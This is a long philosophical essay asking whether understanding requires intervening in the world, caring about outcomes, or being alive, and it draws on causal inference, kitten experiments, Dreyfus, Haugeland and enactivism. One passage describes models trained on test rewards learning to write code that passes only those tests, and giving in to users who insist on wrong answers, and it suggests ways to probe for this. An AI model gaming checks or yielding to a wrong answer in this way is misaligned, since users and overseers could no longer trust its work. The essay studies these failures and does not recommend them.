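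Accepting this difference doesn't require accepting active inference as a theory of the whole mind, only that animals learn what their own actions cause. Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, explains why that might matter. He usually sees his cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other to appear, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. A creature that has to choose its actions needs to tell causes from correlations, and Clark thinks acting helps it learn to do so.

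### What patient records leave out

A hypothetical drug shows why learning by watching can fail. Half of the patients with a disease have severe cases and half have mild ones. The sickest patients are the most eager to try something, so 80% of those with severe cases take the drug, compared with 20% of those with mild cases. In mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. In severe cases, 40% recover with it and 30% without it. So the drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups.

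With 200 patients, the numbers look like this:

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Severe cases | 80 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| All patients | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

If nobody recorded how severe each case was, a learner sees only the bottom row. Half of the people who took the drug recovered, compared with 70% of the others, so the drug seems to do harm. It actually helps, since the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% if everyone took it and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% if nobody did. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *P*(recovery | drug) is 0.5, while *P*(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.65. The "do" marks an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable instead of observing its value.

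More records of the same kind would not help. A second hospital's records would show exactly the same percentages if severity made no difference there, patients took the drug at random, and the drug reduced recovery from 70% to 50%. A learner with a million of these records could not tell which hospital they came from. Doctors could find out whether the drug helps by tossing a coin to decide who gets it. In the first hospital, the patients on the drug would then do better than the rest, and in the second they would do worse.

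This is the best argument for learning by acting, and it doesn't depend on anything special about brains. But it has limits, because if the records included severity, a learner could calculate the recovery rates within each group, weight the two groups equally and get 65% and 55% without treating anyone. It would have to know that severity is the right thing to adjust for. If the extra column had instead recorded a symptom that the drug relieves, the same procedure could have given a wrong answer, and a learner can't always tell from the records alone which kind of column it has.

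### Reading about experiments

A language model's training text also differs from a file of patient records because it may include the published result of the trial: 65% of patients recovered when a coin toss gave them the drug, and 55% when it didn't. A reader who has never met a patient can learn from this result that the drug works. The information has to come from an intervention, but someone other than the reader can carry it out.

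Clark partly anticipates this. He describes the text that language models learn from as a "verbal fossil trail" of human action, and compares such a model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but can't run new ones. He means this as a serious limitation, but most of us are in roughly the same position with medicine, and we don't usually say that a well-informed patient fails to understand why she should take an antibiotic.

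Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) argue in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that a learner trained only on human data may be unable to go beyond what people know and have expressed. They concede that acting may turn out to be unnecessary if the data are large and varied enough, since the data could already include every relevant dependence. The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a learner can combine two published results into a conclusion that neither research team drew. But combining existing results won't reveal the effect of a new drug if none of them bear on it.

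A passive learner might also not know what an experiment is for. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn this by watching. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, some of which influenced others. The network learned to imitate records of an expert that first changed the variables to see what happened, then used its findings to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training worlds, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test worlds. The network could act for the first time in the test worlds, and it experimented, discovered the link and used it. Its choices fitted correct causal reasoning better than they fitted simpler rules based on correlation.

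Lampinen's group also tried a more complex task in which the possible causes were perfectly correlated in the training data, as in a hospital where every patient with a severe case takes the drug and no patient with a mild case does. Statistics can't separate the causes in such data, but learners that also received explanations in words still generalised correctly. A language model trained only to predict text also learned experimental strategies from a few worked examples that included reasoning.

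These results are strong evidence against the idea that only a learner who has experimented can learn how to experiment. But experiments are still necessary. The network learned by watching an expert who had acted, and it could solve the test worlds only because it was allowed to act in them, since it could not have worked out in advance from any general strategy that D influenced E.

### The kittens on the carousel

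The classic evidence that acting matters for animals comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit apparatus like a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other, which sat in a basket on the opposite side and couldn't walk. The walls had the same stripes all the way round, so the two kittens saw much the same things, but only the first controlled what it saw by walking.

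Held and Hein then put each kitten on a narrow bridge between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one covered with glass. In twelve trials each, the active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose more or less at random. Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they were passengers. The same kitten passed the test with its "active" eye and failed with the other. This difference is hard to explain by temperament, so it partly addresses the worry that the passive kittens in the earlier experiment were just slow or frightened.

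Attention is a more serious problem. Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had been bored. They gave some kittens that couldn't walk around a track with toy racing cars to watch. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to look at did not. So walking may have mattered in 1963 because it made the kittens pay attention. (Walk's kittens could still move their heads, so they were not entirely passive either.)

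Held's research on people ran into similar trouble. He and his colleagues had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked about learned to compensate, but those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. Steering the wheelchair themselves didn't help either, which suggested that people had to practise the action they would be tested on. But several later groups found that people could adapt without moving themselves, and some found that they could adapt without any movement at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the area thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock had already proposed the obvious explanation, that movement matters only because it makes certain information available. The coin toss in the drug example also matters only because of the information it makes available.

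Stepping down on the shallow side is a skill, like swimming, so even if Held and Hein were entirely right, they would have shown only that one visual skill requires practice.

### Recognising actions one has never performed

One version of the claim that understanding needs action concerns how we understand what other people do. According to *motor theories* of perception, we recognise someone's movement by unconsciously imitating it in our own motor system. If these theories are right, people born without arms should find hand movements hard to recognise, because they have never made one.

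Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this prediction in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*. Across eight experiments, people born with absent or severely shortened arms perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people, "despite some variability". Both groups also saw a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it was, unless the next position would have been awkward for a real arm. Psychologists had taken this illusion as a sign of inner imitation, which these participants couldn't have carried out. The sample was tiny, though. *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception*, a conference abstract on eight such experiments, reports five participants without upper limbs.

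A later experiment gave mixed results. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) used animations that show a moving body only as a set of dots. People born without arms were significantly less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions when the animations were degraded, but not when they were intact. The article also reports that these participants recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. Having made a movement therefore seems to help people recognise it when they can't see it well.

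There is some evidence of larger effects. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether pictures showed left or right hands. People born with one hand made more errors than both people with two hands and people who had lost a hand later. But people born with one hand have never moved or seen the other, so the result doesn't separate the effect of moving one's own hand from the effect of seeing it.

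*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports, by contrast, that people whose faces had been paralysed from birth could still recognise expressions efficiently. The article calls this an "existence proof" but acknowledges that inner imitation may still contribute to recognition in most people, and that those with paralysis may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate.

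A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, however, and people born without arms can understand what others do with their hands. This doesn't show that a system could understand hand actions without ever having acted, since these people still handle things, often with their feet, and have pursued their own aims since infancy. If action is necessary for understanding, it can be quite different from the action being understood.

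### Machines that act

The argument in *Generating meaning* also depends on the claim that generative AI learns passively. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) replied to the group around Pezzulo and Friston that passivity is a matter of degree. People carry out a chatbot's plans and put its text on websites, and other software uses its output. Some of the results end up in the text that trains the next model. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that language models do act, but mostly lack a fast way to perceive the effects of their actions.

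It seems too generous to call all of this action. A weather forecast can keep thousands of people at home, but the program that produced it isn't engaging with traffic. Kulveit and colleagues are more persuasive about the missing feedback. They imagine someone whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras and who wants to know which of the figures is her. Knowing her hair colour would help, but she could also just wave. Waving works only if she sees the result soon enough to connect it with what she did. A model that learns about the effects of its answers a year later, mixed in with everything else on the internet, would struggle to make that connection.

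Some present systems have a much shorter loop. Clark wrote in January 2024 that text-predicting AIs had no practical ability to intervene on the world, which was a fair description of text-only models. But a tool-using agent can change one line of a program, leave the rest alone, run the program again and read the error message. This is an intervention in the same sense as in the drug example. The agent usually retains what it learns this way only while a record of it remains in the model's input or in external memory.

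ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well such systems learn by acting. It consists of small, unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The solver has to find out what moves do by trying them, and work out what counts as success. People can solve all of the environments. The best score by a leading AI model was 0.37% in the March version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, and 0.50% in an April revision. At the time, these scores were good evidence for the view that systems built on text prediction couldn't find out the rules of a new world.

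By September that evidence no longer held. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differed because the model played through different harnesses. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's model and which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the input it has available at each step. The fair comparison with the spring is therefore 62.7%, still an enormous rise.

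The gap between the two scores also makes sense if the model learns by acting. A model with fixed parameters can learn a game's rules only from the record of its own moves and their results. A harness that preserves the useful parts of that record gives the model more to learn from, which may explain much of the gap. The system that learned the rules is then the model together with its harness, so S in "Does S understand T?" has to include both.

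The result doesn't show that passive training is sufficient, because companies now commonly train models of this kind with rewards for what they do as well as on text, and the test scores don't separate the two contributions. The scores also don't show how well such a system would work in a kitchen, where actions take time and some mistakes can't be undone. But they do show that the premise "machines only watch" is false of some current machines.

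### Interaction as a route and as evidence

*Generating meaning* describes testing models by intervention as "essential to the development of genuine understanding", which leaves open that the finished understanding consists of something else, such as a model of causes. Even this claim about development is too strong if it applies to every learner. Lampinen's network learned a strategy for finding causes before it had acted, and a reader can learn what a drug does from someone else's trial. A weaker claim is well supported. When observation can't separate the possible causes, somebody has to intervene, and the learner has to do it if nobody else has done so and reported the result. How often a learner has to intervene depends on the subject. Someone repairing an unfamiliar machine has to do it constantly, while a student of Latin grammar hardly ever does.

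The experiments give almost no support to the constitutive reading. Suppose an agent works out the rules of a game by playing it, and an engineer copies the agent, with its memory, onto a second computer. The copy has never made a move, yet it can explain the rules, predict what a move will do and say how an earlier game would have gone if the original had moved differently. A defender of the constitutive reading can insist, as Pritchard might, that understanding requires the right history. The defender would then be denying that the copy understands because of its history, and nothing about the kittens or the drug shows why history should matter.

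Interaction is most useful as evidence. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to press it a hundred times and let it choose between the goal that the door opens at most *k* times and the goal that it opens more than *k* times. A capable agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first as we raise *k* to about 70, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7. By repeating this for other actions and states, we can reconstruct the agent's model from its behaviour alone. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model has to be. An agent that only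 has to achieve immediate results need not have such a model.

The theorem applies however the agent learned, so it doesn't support the view that agents must learn by acting. It assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, so it doesn't cover cases like the unrecorded severity. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that anything inside the agent uses that information as a model. A version of Block's machine with a stored move for every possible situation would pass the same test.

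Even so, success at many different goals in an unfamiliar environment is better evidence of understanding than a good description of that environment, because the agent could have copied the description. Failure is weaker evidence against understanding. The well-read woman would fail every test that involved getting into the water, and a language model that can't press the button may still know what the button does.

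## Things mattering to the one who understands

A tradition that begins with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger holds that understanding requires implication, meaning that how things turn out must matter to whoever understands them. An agent can learn by trial and error which button opens a door without caring whether the door opens. Someone else gave it that goal, and it would have learned to keep the door shut just as readily. According to the tradition, this indifference stops the agent from understanding doors.

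### Hammers and familiar rooms

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that we first encounter objects through their uses, rather than perceiving neutral properties and then deciding what the objects are good for. A carpenter at work treats her hammer as something to drive nails with, not as a piece of steel on a wooden handle. The nails hold a roof together, and the roof keeps somebody dry. If the hammer is too heavy, she notices that it gets in the way of the job. She sees it as an object of a certain weight only when she steps back from the work. Every such chain of purposes ends with a person whose own life is an issue for her. Heidegger calls having one's life at issue in this way *care*, a term he doesn't use to mean affection or worry.

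The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades applying this idea to computers. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he describes what happens when we walk into a familiar kind of room. We ignore the dust, unless we are janitors. We don't notice whether the windows are open, unless it is hot, and then we know what to do. But someone who walked into a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room with a complete list of what such rooms contain would still not know what to pay attention to.

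This is a plausible description of human experience, but it leaves open whether a different sort of being could start from neutral facts and reach the same understanding. The early AI researchers were in effect trying to build such a being, and Dreyfus's best argument is about the trouble they ran into.

### Which facts bear on the situation

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed the sentence "The box was in the pen" as a problem for machine translation. Many languages have different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so the translator has to know which one is meant. A person realises that a box wouldn't fit in a fountain pen. A program can store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it also stores their colours, prices and uses, and it needs some way to pick out size as the relevant fact. Trying out combinations of facts soon becomes hopeless. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and about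 166 million sets of three. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had hoped that ten million facts would cover common sense, which would make about 50 trillion pairs.

A rule to compare sizes whenever one thing is in another, and to assume boxes of the usual size, would fix this example but not every case. As Pagondiotis and Haugeland point out in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, the sentence before might have been "They never found the microfilm". Then the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. So the rule needs an exception for spy stories, and the program needs a way to recognise a spy story, which takes more facts and more rules about when to use them. Dreyfus calls such higher-level rules "just more meaningless facts". He was replying to Douglas Lenat, who relied on them to speed up the search in Cyc, his project to write down the everyday knowledge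 that people take for granted. Dreyfus adds that the more such a program knows, the longer it takes to find the relevant fact, whereas a person who knows a situation well finds it faster.

He concludes that some things stand out to us as relevant because we are already involved in what is going on, with interests, feelings and bodies, and not because we have a further piece of knowledge.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants to state all of common sense in rules, because at some point a system must respond to what is relevant without consulting a rule about relevance. But the regress doesn't show that this requires involvement, since any process that doesn't work by looking up rules might do it.

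### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus predicted the failure of symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence from explicit facts and rules. In 1992 he thought it highly likely that this programme would be over by the end of the century, though he acknowledged that nobody had proved that it could not succeed. He was largely right, since the systems that now hold conversations are networks trained without Lenat's list of facts.

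Dreyfus's predictions about what computers could do without bodies have held up much worse. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he considered machines that would type what a person said, which phones now do. He thought further progress unlikely because listeners hear the same sound differently depending on what they expect it to mean. He also argued that recognising complex patterns is a bodily skill, which a digital computer could not reproduce even if someone put it on wheels.

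In 1992, Dreyfus discussed Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus's opponents cited her as evidence that one can get common sense from text. He replied that she had feelings, social skills and a body that other people moved around in the world, and that these might be necessary for learning common sense even from books. His reply was reasonable at the time, but language models that learned mostly from text have since acquired much of what he meant by common sense.

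Lenat worried about the pronoun in "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" refers to the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it", the word refers to the window. Dreyfus thought that we settle such cases by imagining how we would feel and what we would do. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested programs on similarly ambiguous pronouns, and Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reports that researchers who had long emphasized the problem of common sense now concede that language models have overcome it. Some critics dispute that the challenge ever tested common sense. Even so, Dreyfus would probably not have expected a disembodied program to pass it.

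Dreyfus was right that relevance couldn't come from ever more rules, but language models show he was wrong to think that an interested, embodied person was the only alternative. For each token, a transformer calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, using parameters adjusted in training, rather than searching through a list of facts. "Microfilm" can therefore change how it processes "pen" without any rule about spies. A network of a given size does the same amount of calculation per token however much it has learned, so extra knowledge doesn't slow it down.

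Part of Dreyfus's claim, that facts are relevant only in relation to somebody's concerns, doesn't depend on how well a machine performs. The size of the box matters because someone is looking for microfilm. A language model that picks out the right facts is picking out those that matter to people, and it can do so because people's concerns shaped the text it learned from. One might call this derived relevance, by analogy with derived intentionality. The model may still understand the situation. A court interpreter may not care who wins the case, yet she has to know what matters to both sides in order to translate well. Dreyfus could answer that she knows what it is for a case to matter because other things matter to her. That claim is about the source or nature of her understanding, so a machine that translated just as well wouldn't refute it.

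### From chess moves to embarrassment

John Haugeland, a philosopher influenced by Dreyfus, made a similar claim about reading. His essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) describes four kinds of *holism*, or ways in which one can understand a part only through a larger whole.

*Holism of intentional interpretation* applies even to chess. Suppose someone claims that an unfamiliar device is playing chess. One of its outputs can count as a queen move only if others count as knight and bishop moves, because a move makes sense only on the board produced by earlier moves.

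*Common-sense holism* concerns background knowledge. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" is grammatically ambiguous, but a reader who knows why people hang up wet coats will take "it" to mean the raincoat. Any piece of common sense might be needed to understand the next sentence, and one can't predict which.

In *situation holism*, the reader must keep track of a whole state of affairs that no single sentence describes. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, reproduces Haugeland's story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock. Khoja pulls until it breaks loose, falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud to have put it back. The story never mentions a reflection, and the ending makes sense only to a reader who sees both what has happened and what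 Khoja thinks has happened.

*Existential holism* depends on the reader rather than the text. A friend of Haugeland's had a pet rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, to applause. Haugeland thinks the story is funny mainly because she was embarrassed, and that only someone whose own sense of self can be awkwardly compromised can appreciate this. In another of his stories, Ralph asks Lucifer why he was thrown out of heaven. Lucifer has Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns. "That's all I said," sighs Lucifer. To get the joke, a reader has to recognise the temptation to pass off a terrible betrayal as a small slip.

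Haugeland concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can read, and that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought this applied to nearly all ordinary conversation, because people rarely talk about anything without their lives coming into it, except for a few restricted subjects such as chess or airline reservations.

Haugeland supports this with a translation test. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful, and he says a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. This was a good challenge in 1979, but a language model can learn from other people's stories that undressing in public is embarrassing, and there is little reason to expect it to choose the word for "stupid". Lemelin accepts that today's models appear to satisfy the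 conditions Haugeland set for the kinds of holism that come before existential holism. If a model can also translate the story about the rat, then either caring isn't necessary for understanding it, or translation was never a test of understanding. Haugeland's followers need a reason to prefer the second conclusion.

### Refusing an impossible result

Haugeland's later work offers one that doesn't involve jokes. It starts from the question of how anything can be *about* anything else. He thinks this amounts to asking how someone can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves.

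Suppose a nurse weighs a baby at four kilograms on Monday and two on Tuesday. A spreadsheet will accept both numbers. The nurse won't, because a healthy-looking baby can't have lost half its weight overnight. She weighs it again, checks the scale, and asks whether someone has swapped two babies. She understands the reading as being about a baby because she knows what babies can't do and won't put up with a result that requires it. In outline, and with the nurse in place of Haugeland's scientists, the argument runs:

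1. To grasp something as an object is to be able to get it wrong, by standards that the object itself may fail to meet or show to be mistaken.
2. Applying such standards means recognising when results conflict with them.
3. Someone who notices a conflict and lets it pass isn't really holding anything to a standard, so she must refuse it and try to put it right.
4. Refusing takes a commitment to getting the thing right, since ignoring the conflict is usually easier.
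5. So grasping an object requires commitment.

In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland uses science as his example. Scientists have principles that rule out many conceivable results, and experiments that might produce those results anyway. Someone who didn't give a damn about a clash between them couldn't be a scientist. Haugeland calls dealing with such clashes ordinary responsibility. Occasionally, though, the clashes persist despite every effort, and scientists then need a deeper responsibility, which means being prepared to give up the whole framework and perhaps their standing as experts with it. He thinks people must show this deeper responsibility too, at least sometimes, if there is to be any original intentionality of the human kind.

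The argument is much better than the one about the rat, because it explains what caring contributes. But it seems to set the standard too high. Haugeland says that, as far as we know, only human beings have this kind of intentionality. Yet a cat waiting by the sofa where a mouse disappeared seems to have a thought about the mouse, and that thought is wrong if the mouse has gone. A defender can reply that the cat is merely surprised and doesn't hold its expectations to any standard. Step 1 would then be a claim about only one sophisticated kind of grasping.

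The other weak point is step 4, because machines refuse things too. A hospital could program its records system to reject any weight that differs from the previous day's by more than 10%. Haugeland answers that a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority, while people can decide whether to follow a rule. He rejects as "absurd, and even vile" the idea that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just running a higher-priority program.

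This isn't much of an argument. A computer has to carry out its instructions, but a nurse's neurons have to obey the laws of chemistry too, and Haugeland himself says that every physical object follows rules in that sense. If the nurse can still refuse, we need a separate reason to think that a trained network running on a computer can't. A more promising reply is that the hospital's rule is fixed. When a premature baby on a drip does gain more than a tenth of its weight overnight, the program will reject a correct reading, and someone else must see that the rule is at fault. Commitment is to the truth about the baby rather than to the rule, so it can lead someone to change the rule.

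### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith uses a similar contrast to assess AI in general. *Reckoning* is the calculation that computers are good at, including what neural networks do. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk by Smith, defines *judgment* as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith expects reckoning systems to change the world but thinks that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment.

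drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a blog review of his book on the subject, quotes a helpful example. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file onto the wrong stick, which might happen to anyone. Smith's complaint is that it has no way of distinguishing *this stick* from *whatever is in the slot*, so for the computer nothing has gone wrong. A system with judgment knows that its representation and the stick are different things. It also *defers* to the stick, meaning that if the two disagree, it is the representation that has to change.

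An ordinary copying program lacks this distinction, but a tool-using agent could note the stick's serial number when it receives the request, check it again before copying, and report if someone has swapped the stick. The agent would then be treating the stick as something its description might not fit. Smith could reply that the agent doesn't care about the difference. David Chapman, whose game-playing programs Dreyfus discusses as an attempt at "Heideggerian AI", suggests in a comment on the review that we have no clear idea what it could mean to actually care about the world. drossbucket is similarly unsure which parts of Smith's account describe a mechanism and which describe an ideal. Smith also connects judgment with wisdom, and even virtue. That may be a good account of judgment, but it can't be a condition on understanding in general, because many foolish and unprincipled people can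 tell one USB stick from another.

### An extra, or a change throughout

Lemelin argues that caring changes a person's capacity to process language. He calls this view *transformative*, adapting a distinction that the philosopher Matthew Boyle drew between human and animal perception. He rejects *additive* views, on which people and language models share the same capacity and people also care. He also rejects the comparison of machine understanding to flight, which people often make because an aeroplane really flies although it doesn't flap its wings. He thinks that what a language model does with a text is a different activity from reading, however similar the results.

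Lemelin gets this from Heidegger's account of care as a structure in time. A person finds herself in circumstances she didn't choose, is absorbed in what she is doing, and is always heading towards something she might become. Lemelin matches these three aspects of care to Haugeland's kinds of holism. Common sense is inherited from the past, the fixed rules of a domain like chess belong to the present, and following a situation means anticipating what comes next. In a human life the three can't be separated, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as skills that a machine could acquire one at a time until they added up to understanding.

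This protects Haugeland's view from the success of language models, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts Heidegger's account of care. Lemelin grants that the models' performance is often indistinguishable from ours, but he denies that the capacity is the same because he thinks no objects are "available" to a system without care. He also says that this lack of care explains the models' indifference to the stakes of what they say, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Such cases don't favour his view over the additive one, which equally predicts that a system without concern will sometimes say dreadful things.

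The views differ about what should happen when a person stops caring. If concern is an addition to understanding, she could lose it and still understand what people say. If concern is part of all understanding, losing it should change how she understands everything.

### A man who no longer cares

Damage to the basal ganglia or the frontal lobes can make people severely apathetic. Such a person may sit for hours without starting anything and, when asked, say that nothing is on his mind. Yet he may answer sensibly when someone speaks to him. Suppose such a man listens as his daughter explains that she has sold her house because the roof leaked. He shows no interest, but if asked, he can say why she sold it, that she would have stayed if the roof hadn't leaked, and that she seemed upset. He therefore passes Woodward's test for understanding why.

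It would be very odd to say that he didn't understand her. If he did, people can understand a particular thing even when it doesn't matter to them at the time, and understanding in general doesn't seem to collapse when concern is greatly reduced. This favours the additive view.

One reply from Heidegger's followers is that the man still cares a little. He answers truthfully when silence would be easier, and if his wife said that the daughter had sold her car, he might correct her. This is probably true of most real patients, but it means that understanding requires very little caring. Another reply is that he learned what houses and daughters are while they mattered to him, and has kept that understanding. This is also plausible, but it requires caring only while understanding develops, and leaves open whether a system could reach the same state by another route.

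The reply closest to Heidegger is that care isn't a feeling or motive that a person can lose. He counted neglecting things and leaving them undone as deficient forms of concern, which a stone can't have. An apathetic man's condition is a misfortune because he is still someone whose life is going badly. This reply is consistent, but it makes the transformative view nearly impossible to test on people, because no living person could lack care in the required sense. It also means that a machine's failure to show interest isn't enough to show that it lacks care. That conclusion requires an account of what makes the man, but not the machine, capable of care.

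### A model that corrects itself

A machine trained to check its own work is the opposite case, since it behaves as if it cared but may have nothing at stake. Suppose a model is rewarded when an automatic check finds that its answers to mathematical problems are correct. Attempts in which it happens to test a result, find a contradiction and start again succeed more often, so training strengthens this habit. After training, the model may calculate that a train is travelling at 4,000 kilometres an hour, write that this can't be right, and find the line where it confused metres with kilometres. Given the baby's weights, it may well suggest checking the scale.

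Such a model recognises a conflict, rejects the result and tries to correct it, which is most of what Haugeland requires. Unlike the hospital's rule, it can also take account of the drip. His supporters will say that it doesn't care about the answer because it was trained to do this for rewards. But how a behaviour was trained is weak evidence about whether the learner cares. Parents and teachers use praise to train children to check their sums, and some of those children grow up to care a great deal about mathematics.

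The more important question is what the model has become committed to. A model rewarded for code that passes certain tests may learn to write code that handles only those tests, like a student who wants the mark and has no interest in the subject. One can investigate this by giving it problems where the answer that passes the check isn't the right one, or by having a user insist on a wrong answer to see whether it gives in. A model that keeps to the right answer in subjects it wasn't rewarded for has something that works like a commitment to the truth, while one that gives in easily has at most a habit of looking careful. Models can have this commitment to different degrees, as people do.

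Haugeland's deeper responsibility is harder to find in a model. A scientist who gives up a theory she has worked on for thirty years loses a part of her life. A model may abandon an approach after many pages of work, but it loses nothing that it minds losing, so it is also less tempted to cling to a bad theory.

### Whether caring has to be felt

On a functional view, to care about something is to be in a state that makes one look out for conflicts, take trouble over them, resist easier ways out, and in the end reconsider one's own standards. A machine could have such a state, and some models may already have a weak and patchy version of it. Haugeland's later argument gives no reason to ask for more, because it depends entirely on what commitment *does*. A nurse who is bored and thinking about her lunch is still holding a reading to a standard if she weighs the baby again because the number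 can't be right. Smith's description of judgment as dispassionate also suggests that no particular feeling is necessary, although he rejects any sharp division between reason and emotion.

The opposing view is that a state can do all this without anything mattering to the system that has it. A thermostat works to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. A more complicated device might resist interference and revise its methods, but on this view the added complexity wouldn't make it care either. Things matter only to a subject for whom they can go well or badly, and that requires feeling. Haugeland's examples from 1979 fit this view better, because it is hard to see what embarrassment would be if nobody ever felt it.

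The apathetic man is a problem for the second view if it requires a feeling about each thing one understands. Its defenders can claim instead that an understander must be capable of feeling, or must once have been. But then they need to explain how a feeling the man no longer has helps him to follow his daughter's story, when a functional state seems enough to explain it. They also have to show how this requirement differs from requiring conscious experience, since their argument no longer relies on refusal and commitment.

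The functional answer is more convincing for understanding why a house was sold or why a reading must be wrong than for understanding embarrassment or loss, where having felt the thing may be part of understanding it. It also leaves one of Heidegger's points unanswered, because even if the model keeps firmly to its standards, they may still serve only other people's purposes. One way to give a system its own purposes, without first settling whether it feels anything, would be to make its continued existence depend on what it does, as a living thing's does.

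## Living bodies with something to lose

According to the *enactive approach*, meaning begins with the fact that a living thing, even a bacterium, has to keep working to stay alive. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced this approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson developed its account of life in *Mind in Life* (2007). Enactivists hold that because things can go well or badly for a bacterium, its surroundings have meaning for it, and that human understanding is a much richer form of the same thing. They think present machines have no understanding of their own, because nothing that happens is good or bad for them.

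### How sugar comes to matter

In the early 1970s Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word *autopoiesis*, meaning self-production, for what they thought distinguishes living things from everything else. The standard example is a single cell, in which chemical reactions make the membrane and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. The parts of a watch also serve one another, but they don't make one another. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who described a tree as "both cause and effect of itself".

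A cell can also fail, because its molecules break down and its energy runs out. If its reactions stop, it usually falls apart. Enactivists call this vulnerability *precariousness*. The philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's, thought it explained why organisms have a stake in what happens to them. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, an organism needs food to survive.

The standard so far is crude, because it counts anything that doesn't kill the cell as equally good for it. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect that one is heading for failure and change course. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches zero. Two cells each have 20 units, but one is losing 2 a minute and will die in ten minutes if nothing changes, while the other is gaining 2 a minute. By the crude standard they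 are doing equally well, since both are alive, but an adaptive cell responds to whether its energy is falling or rising.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar is rising, so over many runs it drifts towards the sugar. Sugar is food only for creatures that can live on it. In enactivism, *sense-making* is a living system's evaluation of its surroundings by what they mean for its survival and way of life. Thompson, whom Wheeler (2011) quotes in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, considers sense-making "cognition in its minimal biological form".

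The whole account runs like this:

1. A living system produces itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. It can fail, so some events are good for it and others are bad.
3. It regulates itself before it fails, so it responds to what is better or worse.
4. Things around it thereby have significance for it.
5. This significance is the simplest form of cognition, and the richer forms grow out of it.

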